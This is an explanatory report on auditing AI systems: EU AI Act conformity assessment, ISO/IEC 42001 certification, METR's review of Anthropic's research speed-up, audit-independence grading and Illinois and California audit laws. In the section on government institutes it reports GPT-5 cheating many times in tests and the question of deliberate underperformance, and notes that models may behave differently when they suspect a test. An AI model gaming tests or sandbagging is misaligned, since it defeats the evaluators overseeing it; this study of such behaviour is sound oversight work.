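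The notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only if it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity, and it must give reasons for its request. This restriction may not matter much for the stadium software, which can be tested quite well from the outside by showing it faces. It would matter more for a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, because a tester without access to the model might never think to create them.

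The notified body issues a certificate if the system complies, and otherwise must refuse and explain why. If the system fails because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again.

If the company later wants to install a new face-matching model, it has to tell the notified body, which decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Providers therefore benefit from describing future changes broadly, and the notified body has to judge how broad a description it can accept.

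The notified body also periodically audits the company to check that it still follows its approved procedures. It can enter the premises where the company develops the system and run further tests. Annex VII does not set a frequency for these audits.

### Products with AI inside

The Act originally allowed some products to pass assessment without a review of the maker's quality management. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this made the assessment inconclusive for AI that keeps learning or that nobody can fully explain. Such a system may behave differently a year after the inspection, so an assessor also needs to know how the company detects and handles changes.

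The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus added the missing check on quality management but dropped the passages on examining documentation and running tests. Jacobs and colleagues objected that, for some products, this would have allowed an assessor to examine only the organisation and not the AI system. The adopted text requires assessors to examine both and keeps the periodic audits, which addresses most of this criticism.

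An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the law covering the product it belongs to requires an outside assessment, and most of those laws were written before anyone expected the products to contain AI. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, so custom-made software that informs a diagnosis can fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements even if a wrong answer could kill the patient.

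Some product laws also let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

### Who may be a notified body

According to the European Commission's *Article 31* page, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, though the body may use an assessed system that it needs for its own operations. The body may not do any work that could compromise its judgement, particularly consultancy.

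These rules are stricter than New York's, but the provider still chooses and pays its assessor, and Article 31 sets no limit on how much of a notified body's income may come from one client.

The Omnibus makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, responsible for assessing a small group of the systems that need an outside check. These include systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer and systems that form part of a very large online platform. The Commission passes the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. The provider still pays the fee, but the Commission can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. Because products are mostly excluded and the other seven areas use internal control, this arrangement will probably apply mainly to biometric tools.

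A notified body needs permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. It can subcontract only if its own staff can judge the subcontractor's work. The Omnibus also introduced codes that limit what each body may assess. The stadium company would look for a body with the codes for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. Emerging technologies, including AI agents, have a separate code, so a body with the image and video code is not automatically allowed to assess agents.

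Each country has at least one notifying authority that assesses, designates and monitors these bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 28* page. Under Article 37 of the AI Act, the Commission must investigate if there is reason to doubt a body's competence.

### Delays in designating them

Article 35 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and the work each may do. Designation has been slow, so anyone who needs an assessor would benefit from checking the list early.

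Governments are responsible for part of the delay. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported in 2025 that some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. Without such an authority in its country, even a skilled testing firm could not be designated.

The Omnibus lets bodies that already assess medical devices or other listed products check the AI requirements too, if an authority has verified that they meet the main conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where product law provides for it, they can submit one application and undergo one assessment for both laws. These changes should help medical devices more than biometrics, which have no older group of notified bodies to draw on.

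### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The conformity assessment covers the system as the provider sells it. The deployer describes its own use of the system in a separate document, the fundamental rights impact assessment, which it writes before first use.

activeMind.legal's *Article 27*, a copy of the provision, lists who must write one. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services have to do so for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. So does anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that filters CVs does not.

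The city in the benefits example would have to describe:

- how it will use the software, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the software is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how staff will oversee it
- what the city will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The city then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, as Article 27(3) requires. As a public body, it also enters a summary in the EU database. It does not have to wait for approval, and the Act does not require anyone outside the city to audit the assessment.

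This omission is serious. Staff at the hypothetical benefits office missed 38% of the planted errors even though its paperwork was in order. Whether caseworkers catch errors depends on their workload, training and managers, none of which the software company controls. Even an excellent conformity assessment could not establish whether they do, and the document that does address this may go unchecked. Canada's questionnaire at least leads to a peer review at the higher impact levels.

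The Omnibus makes the assessment easier to write. A deployer that has already done a data protection impact assessment can refer to it or copy the relevant parts. The AI Office will also supply a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. These changes will save a small town a lot of work, but they also make it easier to complete the assessment without thinking.

National governments may be free to require more of public bodies than the AI Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for these bodies, whereas the Act fully harmonises provider duties, which the paper describes as designed to help AI products circulate freely. If that reading is right, a member state could require an outside audit of its own agencies' assessments without waiting for the EU to act.

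### Where the criteria come from

The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not say what that level is. For the stadium software, 98% accuracy might be enough or far too low, depending on how many innocent supporters it stops. The Act leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

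In 2023 the Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment only in October 2025. In July 2026 the European Union gave late standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. It also cited the slow appointment of national authorities.

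Without harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system has to use a notified body. The delay in the standards therefore increased demand for notified bodies, which were also delayed.

The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are unfinished.

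Many systems will have longer to comply. A hiring tool on the market before December 2027 needs no conformity assessment until its provider significantly changes the design, and the provider can keep selling copies of the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company with a weak product therefore has a reason to launch it early and leave it alone, although few AI companies can leave a product unchanged for long.

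### Should standards bodies turn rights into criteria?

With a common standard, neither the stadium company nor its assessor chooses the criteria, and engineers who know how to measure error rates can decide how to measure them. A provider can also prove compliance without following the standard, so the standards committee's decisions are not legally binding.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, that standardisation was arguably where the real rule-making would happen. Standards committees are private, and companies can pay people to sit on them for years, while a group that represents benefit claimants usually cannot. People have also often had to buy standards to read them, though in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards on toy safety. Jacobs and colleagues cite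 a 2025 case in which the European Ombudsman took up how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability when it adopts AI standards.

The objection is strongest for questions that engineering cannot answer. A committee can specify how many faces to test, under what lighting, and how to calculate each ethnic group's error rate, but it has no special authority to decide how many more wrongful stops one group should have to put up with than another. Amsterdam's developers understood the arithmetic well and still had to choose between measures that favoured different people.

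Leaving the number out of the standard would not help. If the standard requires providers to set a limit "appropriate to the context", the stadium company still sets its own limit, and the standard now permits it to. The division of work suggested for the benefits office would also suit this case, with the Commission setting the limits for the most serious uses and the standards specifying the measurements. The Commission could set these limits through common specifications, which the Act already allows it to adopt where standards fall short.

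### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. To be certified, an organisation must assess its risks, set objectives, train its staff, audit itself and have its top managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state which it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

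ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to carry out impact assessments. They must consider how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, document the results, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when something significant changes. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on doing this well, but an organisation can be certified without following it.

The certifier's audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the organisation's documents and decide whether it is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and check records to see whether the organisation does what its documents describe. The organisation must correct any major failure they find before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return every year for a smaller surveillance audit and carry out a fuller one before the certificate expires.

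Auditors look at samples, since nobody could read everything. Suppose a company has 60 AI systems and has never assessed the impact of six of them. The auditors pick eight at random. The chance that all six unassessed systems escape the sample is

(52 × 51 × 50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 0.41.

So the auditors would miss the problem about two times in five. They can catch it more often by choosing the riskiest systems instead of picking at random, provided the company has listed all its systems and described their risks honestly.

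### Who checks the certifiers

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Any firm can offer certificates, so accreditation matters. According to Jacobs and colleagues, each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses private certifiers and monitors them afterwards.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for firms that certify management systems. It bars them from offering consultancy on management systems and requires people who did not take part in the audit to decide whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. Their auditors need to know how to run an audit and understand AI technology, its risks and its effects on people. The firms must also allow enough time for the audit.

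To enforce these rules, an accreditation body reads the certifier's files and sends people to watch its auditors at work. It can suspend or withdraw accreditation if the certifier doesn't meet the rules. A certifier without accreditation may be just as good, but a buyer has to rely on the certifier's own claim. Certificates issued before July 2025 predate ISO/IEC 42006, so a buyer might ask which rules the certifier followed.

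Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not by itself show that a certifier can assess a technical system, because the standard concerns organisations. For the AI Act's notified bodies, the association of European accreditation bodies therefore prefers ISO/IEC 17065, which covers product certification. It reasons that Annex VII requires a notified body to examine the AI system's documentation as well as audit quality management.

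### What a certificate covers

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that it had received an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It listed four services: Bedrock, which lets customers build on AI models from several developers; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not list Rekognition, its software for analysing faces and other images.

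A customer who heard only that Amazon was "ISO 42001 certified" might have assumed that the certificate covered Rekognition. Companies can add services later, so a buyer should check whether the current certificate's scope lists the exact product. Bedrock's certification covers how Amazon manages the service, but not how other companies trained the models it offers.

It also doesn't show how any of the four services behaves. Suppose a certified company decides that its transcription software may get up to 10% of words wrong for speakers with a strong accent. It measures the errors every month, finds 9% and records the result. The auditors would have little reason to object, because the management system is working as intended, but a customer with such an accent might find that error rate unacceptable. Audits of the platforms under the Digital Services Act have the same weakness where auditors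 accept the platforms' own benchmarks.

Auditors still have good reason to check management, because a test result applies to one version of a model and the company may replace that version within months. If an auditor has seen how the company tests new versions and what it does when one fails, that knowledge will remain useful after the next release. Jacobs and colleagues make the same point about quality management under the Act, but they want an assessor to examine both the organisation and the system, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers only the organisation.

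### Whether it counts under the Act

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not make a company compliant with the AI Act. Only harmonised standards whose references are published in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. The European standards organisations have been writing their own quality management standard because the Act has a different purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the Act requires it to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of those objectives.

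The stadium company could still reuse its risk procedures, training records and incident logs when it prepares for the notified body. But it would also have to show that the face-matching software itself meets the Act's requirements, and its certificate would not make up for a failure to recognise faces under floodlights.

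## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers write most of the public evidence about how dangerous their models are. In a safety framework, a company states which dangers it watches for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. A system card describes one model and the tests the company ran on it. In a risk report, the company estimates how much risk its models pose as a group with its safeguards in place. Together these documents are much like an impact assessment, except that the company also sets the criteria.

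Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build their successors, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can make the models safe. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions for reaching the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. The factor of two is less exact than it sounds, because the company still has to decide how to measure capabilities and which earlier period to use.

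In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before because its models had reached the ceiling of its best tests, according to a blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing alarming information it could have withheld. His praise assumed that the company had not left out the worst, which someone with access to its records would have to check.

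### How METR measured the speed-up

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published two documents on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before and how much of the change is due to AI. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* checks what Anthropic wrote about this in August.

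Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and staff use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. The method was therefore closer to the Netherlands Court of Audit's reading of records than to planting errors and counting how many of them staff catch.

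METR's main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index is Anthropic's version of one designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

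From this and other evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Someone who looked only at released models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal scores of unreleased models make this argument hard to maintain. An outside researcher with black-box access to public models could not have discovered this.

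METR had more trouble establishing the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

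In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But a twelvefold gain for researchers can be compatible with a doubling of overall progress, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, shows how. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. In a simple model where researchers' labour L and the compute for experiments K matter equally,

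rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(L × K).

With K unchanged, a two- to threefold increase requires four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also become harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold. This is close to the poll's figure, but the inputs are rough, and METR's earlier research found that people answer such surveys poorly.

### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed by then.

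METR could compare the public risk report with a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold.

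Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. METR calls this "plausible", which seems better supported. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate in the past, whereas METR compared the current rate with one particular period. If progress was slow for part of that period, the later rise would look larger. The threshold also does not make clear whether a doubling counts if AI caused only part of it. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old rate.

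Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Earlier that week, Anthropic had warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Because the threshold covers expectations as well as observations, Anthropic could declare this without accepting that METR was right about July. Outsiders can't tell how much METR's work influenced the decision, because Anthropic submitted the first filing before METR published but after METR's eleven weeks inside the company.

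METR (2026) had also criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would not have learned that Anthropic's argument was weak.

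### Redactions, money and terms

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the confidential details could help other developers speed up their work. METR was free to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions leave the index, its interval and the alternative estimates visible, but hide METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause and its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

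Anthropic's reason is credible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do the same. But a company could use the same reason to withhold almost anything about how it works, and the company decides what to withhold. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, which would at least let someone other than the auditor and the auditee see the evidence. Redactions on this scale are avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from what it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

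METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic gave it free AI model tokens, which METR spent mostly on analysing data. METR has no future fee to lose, but it would need another invitation to assess Anthropic again, because no law required the company to invite it.

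METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its November assessment, though Anthropic decided which non-public information appeared. Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another section of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and methodological details after the company's feedback. But the reviewers saw only the internal risk report, so they had little basis for discovering what it omitted.

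Anthropic announced better terms for outside evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), after signing a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A team from the evaluator METR now has similar access to internal tools as Anthropic's employees. Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026; "Anthropic gives six people at the outside evaluator METR employee-level access"). It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

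### Government institutes and short tests

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test frontier models, often before release. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't depend on developers for money, but they have mostly needed developers' cooperation to test a model early.

A pre-release test is usually narrower than METR's November assessment. In 2025, for example, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs that it could pose a catastrophic risk. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning caught the model cheating many times but suggested that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though such a checklist is reliable only if the company answers accurately.

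Testers observe the model directly, which METR did not do in November. But a few weeks of testing one model would not have shown how fast Anthropic was improving the next. Test results are also weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because it may behave differently than it would in real use.

### A proposal for fuller audits

Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026, before any of these METR reviews. They want auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The contributors include three people from METR and others whose organisations might sell or carry out such audits, so they have some stake in the idea.

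The proposed audits cover four types of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the AI; theft of models or user data; and social effects, such as addiction to chatbots. An auditor would look at the whole company, including its hardware and decision-making, because a model can cause harm inside a company even if it is never released. A model might also pass every test while the company stores its parameters on a poorly protected server.

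The amount of access depends on the level of assurance.

| Level | What the auditor can see and conclude | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly one system, with heavy reliance on what the company supplies | Best current practice, and the baseline for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
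| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, access could include a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews. A few team members might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse data that the company won't share directly.

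Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties. Standard terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Auditors would define their own metrics and criteria instead of checking a company against its own, and could widen the scope of the audit if they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. This improves on the Digital Services Act, under which auditors start from the platforms' own benchmarks. But the auditor would then choose the criteria, and has no more authority than the company to decide how much risk the public should bear.

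METR's November work goes beyond the proposal's level 1 in some respects. Its staff saw confidential data about Anthropic's research and did not simply accept the company's description of the speed-up. But they covered only one risk, and they could not have ruled out deception because Anthropic supplied the records and could refuse requests. METR disclosed its funding and took no fee, but the terms changed between reviews within a few weeks. The proposal accepts redacted public reports as long as the board, the executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full text.

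### Grading an auditor's independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that independence is a matter of degree and that an audit should report how independent it is. They give an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3, and take the lowest as its overall grade. They designed the method for audits of AI agents, including audits by other AI agents.

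An auditor's grade depends on who controls the auditor. Self-review gets the lowest grade. A second team under the same managers ranks above it, and a separate organisation that the auditee pays ranks higher still. An auditor gets the top grade if it has enforceable rights of access and someone other than the auditee appoints and pays it.

The substrate is the set of technical components that an AI system depends on, such as its underlying model, tools and hosting. If an AI auditor shares these with the system it audits, both may miss the same faults. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Then

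probability that both miss it = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

With p at 20%, both miss the fault 4% of the time if their misses are unrelated, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1, in which case the auditor adds nothing. More auditors of the same kind help less than one might expect. The number of independent opinions that n auditors are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so at ρ = 0.5 ten auditors are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

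The evidence grade depends on who could have altered the evidence unnoticed. An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0, and logs that its provider controls get 1. Records that nobody can change unnoticed after they are created get 2. To get 3, the records must also be protected against fabrication when they are created.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an ordinary internal audit of an AI agent, using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure depends on assumed values, including that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, so it illustrates their model of auditing and does not measure real audits.

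These grades help to locate the weaknesses of METR's review, though nobody designed them for a review of this kind. METR is a separate organisation and takes no fee, which puts it at 2 or slightly above. It would need enforceable access to reach 3. Its substrate grade depends on how its staff used the free tokens. The grade would be 3 if people redid every calculation that mattered, and close to 0 if they relied on a Claude model's analysis of data about Claude without checking it. The evidence grade is probably 1 at best, because Anthropic created and kept the records.

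The overall grade would therefore be no higher than 1. An internal Anthropic team could get the same result with the same records, which shows the drawback of reporting only the lowest grade. The three separate grades are more useful because they also show what could be fixed. Anthropic could record each model's benchmark scores with an outside witness on the day it produced them, so that METR would notice any later revision.

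Authentic records can still be incomplete, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to state which population each important record came from, what they excluded and why. This matters for METR's estimate, which falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The grades also do not account for redaction, because they apply to the evidence the auditor saw, and the public saw much less.

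### Security, cost, speed and staff

Developers can reasonably object that auditors who hold their secrets become a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security.

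Keeping the secrets on the developer's premises reduces this risk, and Anthropic has given METR's team office space and company hardware. But Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that an auditing agent is less independent if it runs on the auditee's infrastructure or holds the auditee's credentials. An auditor that works on Anthropic's computers should at least keep a copy of its analysis where the company can't change it.

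METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, which is a small cost for a company of Anthropic's size. An audit of all four types of risk would cost many times more, and donors may not want to pay for one at every developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers and government buyers could require audits, which would give companies a commercial reason to pay. Such requirements would make the payment safeguards more important, because a company that needs a good report to win a contract has more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

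Audits are also slow compared with AI development. METR published its review of the August report sixteen weeks after 15 July, the date of the models discussed. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and that a new release or a serious incident trigger a fresh review, with automated checks in between. Evaluators who already work inside a company could respond faster than a team that has to negotiate access each time, though they might grow too familiar with the people they assess.

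The shortage of qualified people is probably the hardest problem to solve. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong but hold no shares in the company. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same few experts also help governments. METR, for example, is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, letting organisations combine their staff, and creating a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent auditors but would not quickly increase their number.

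Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would let a second, less specialised team check the first team's work. But to check METR's conclusion about the cause of the speed-up, that team would also need the evidence Anthropic redacted.

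## Illinois, California and the White House accord: rules for auditing frontier developers

METR could assess Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it. In 2026 two states and the White House tried to make outside audits of frontier developers routine. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California passed AB 1405, which regulates the auditors. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising among other things to have outsiders check their safety controls.

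### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had transparency and safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill, and the House voted 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

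The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with exceptionally large amounts of computing power and have more than $500 million in annual gross revenue. According to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, the Act covers any frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. A California company therefore has to comply if people use its chatbot in Chicago. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that Illinois, California and New York have together set a national standard in practice. The revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of an audit, but a developer that earns $400 million could train an equally dangerous model without having to be audited.

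Some of the Act's duties begin in January 2027. The framework and audit duties for large developers begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The first report on a full year under the Illinois rules probably won't appear until 2029.

Each large developer must write, publish, follow and annually update a safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity and internal governance, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models it uses internally. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on these frameworks. The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations.

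Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. But the developer still writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. Suppose a company's framework promises that, before every release, a separate team will spend ten working days trying to get the model to help make a pathogen. If the auditor finds that the team had only four days with one model, the company has broken its promise. A breach would be much harder to find if the framework promised only "appropriate testing before release".

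The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can. The auditor can recommend a minimum testing period, but a recommendation carries less weight than a finding of non-compliance. Vague thresholds cause the same problem. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had written, and an Illinois auditor would have to judge compliance from the same wording.

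The auditor must be qualified and independent and have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. This would exclude an engineer who still held shares in the developer, but it doesn't stop an auditing firm from wanting the developer to hire it again the next year.

Carahsoft adds that the Act requires publication of a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the results. Redactions could make the published report much less useful, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Act also exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law, so people may not be able to get the redacted passages from officials.

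The Act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so people who suffer harm cannot sue under it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's Digital Services Act would be $30 million. A developer may worry more about a published finding that it broke its own safety promises than about the fine.

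### California: a register of auditors

California's AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the legislature's official digest of the enacted version and of earlier ones. By 1 January 2029, the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a public AI Auditor Registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The ban applies to unpaid audits too, so a nonprofit such as METR would have to register if its work met the definition.

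Auditors will pay an annual fee, give the agency information about themselves and display a registration number in their advertising. After each audit, the auditor must give the auditee a report with a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

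New York City has no such register for auditors of hiring software. Registration does not establish competence, however, and the digest mentions no examination or required method. It also puts no duty on developers to hire an auditor, so a developer could comply with AB 1405 without ever commissioning an audit. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

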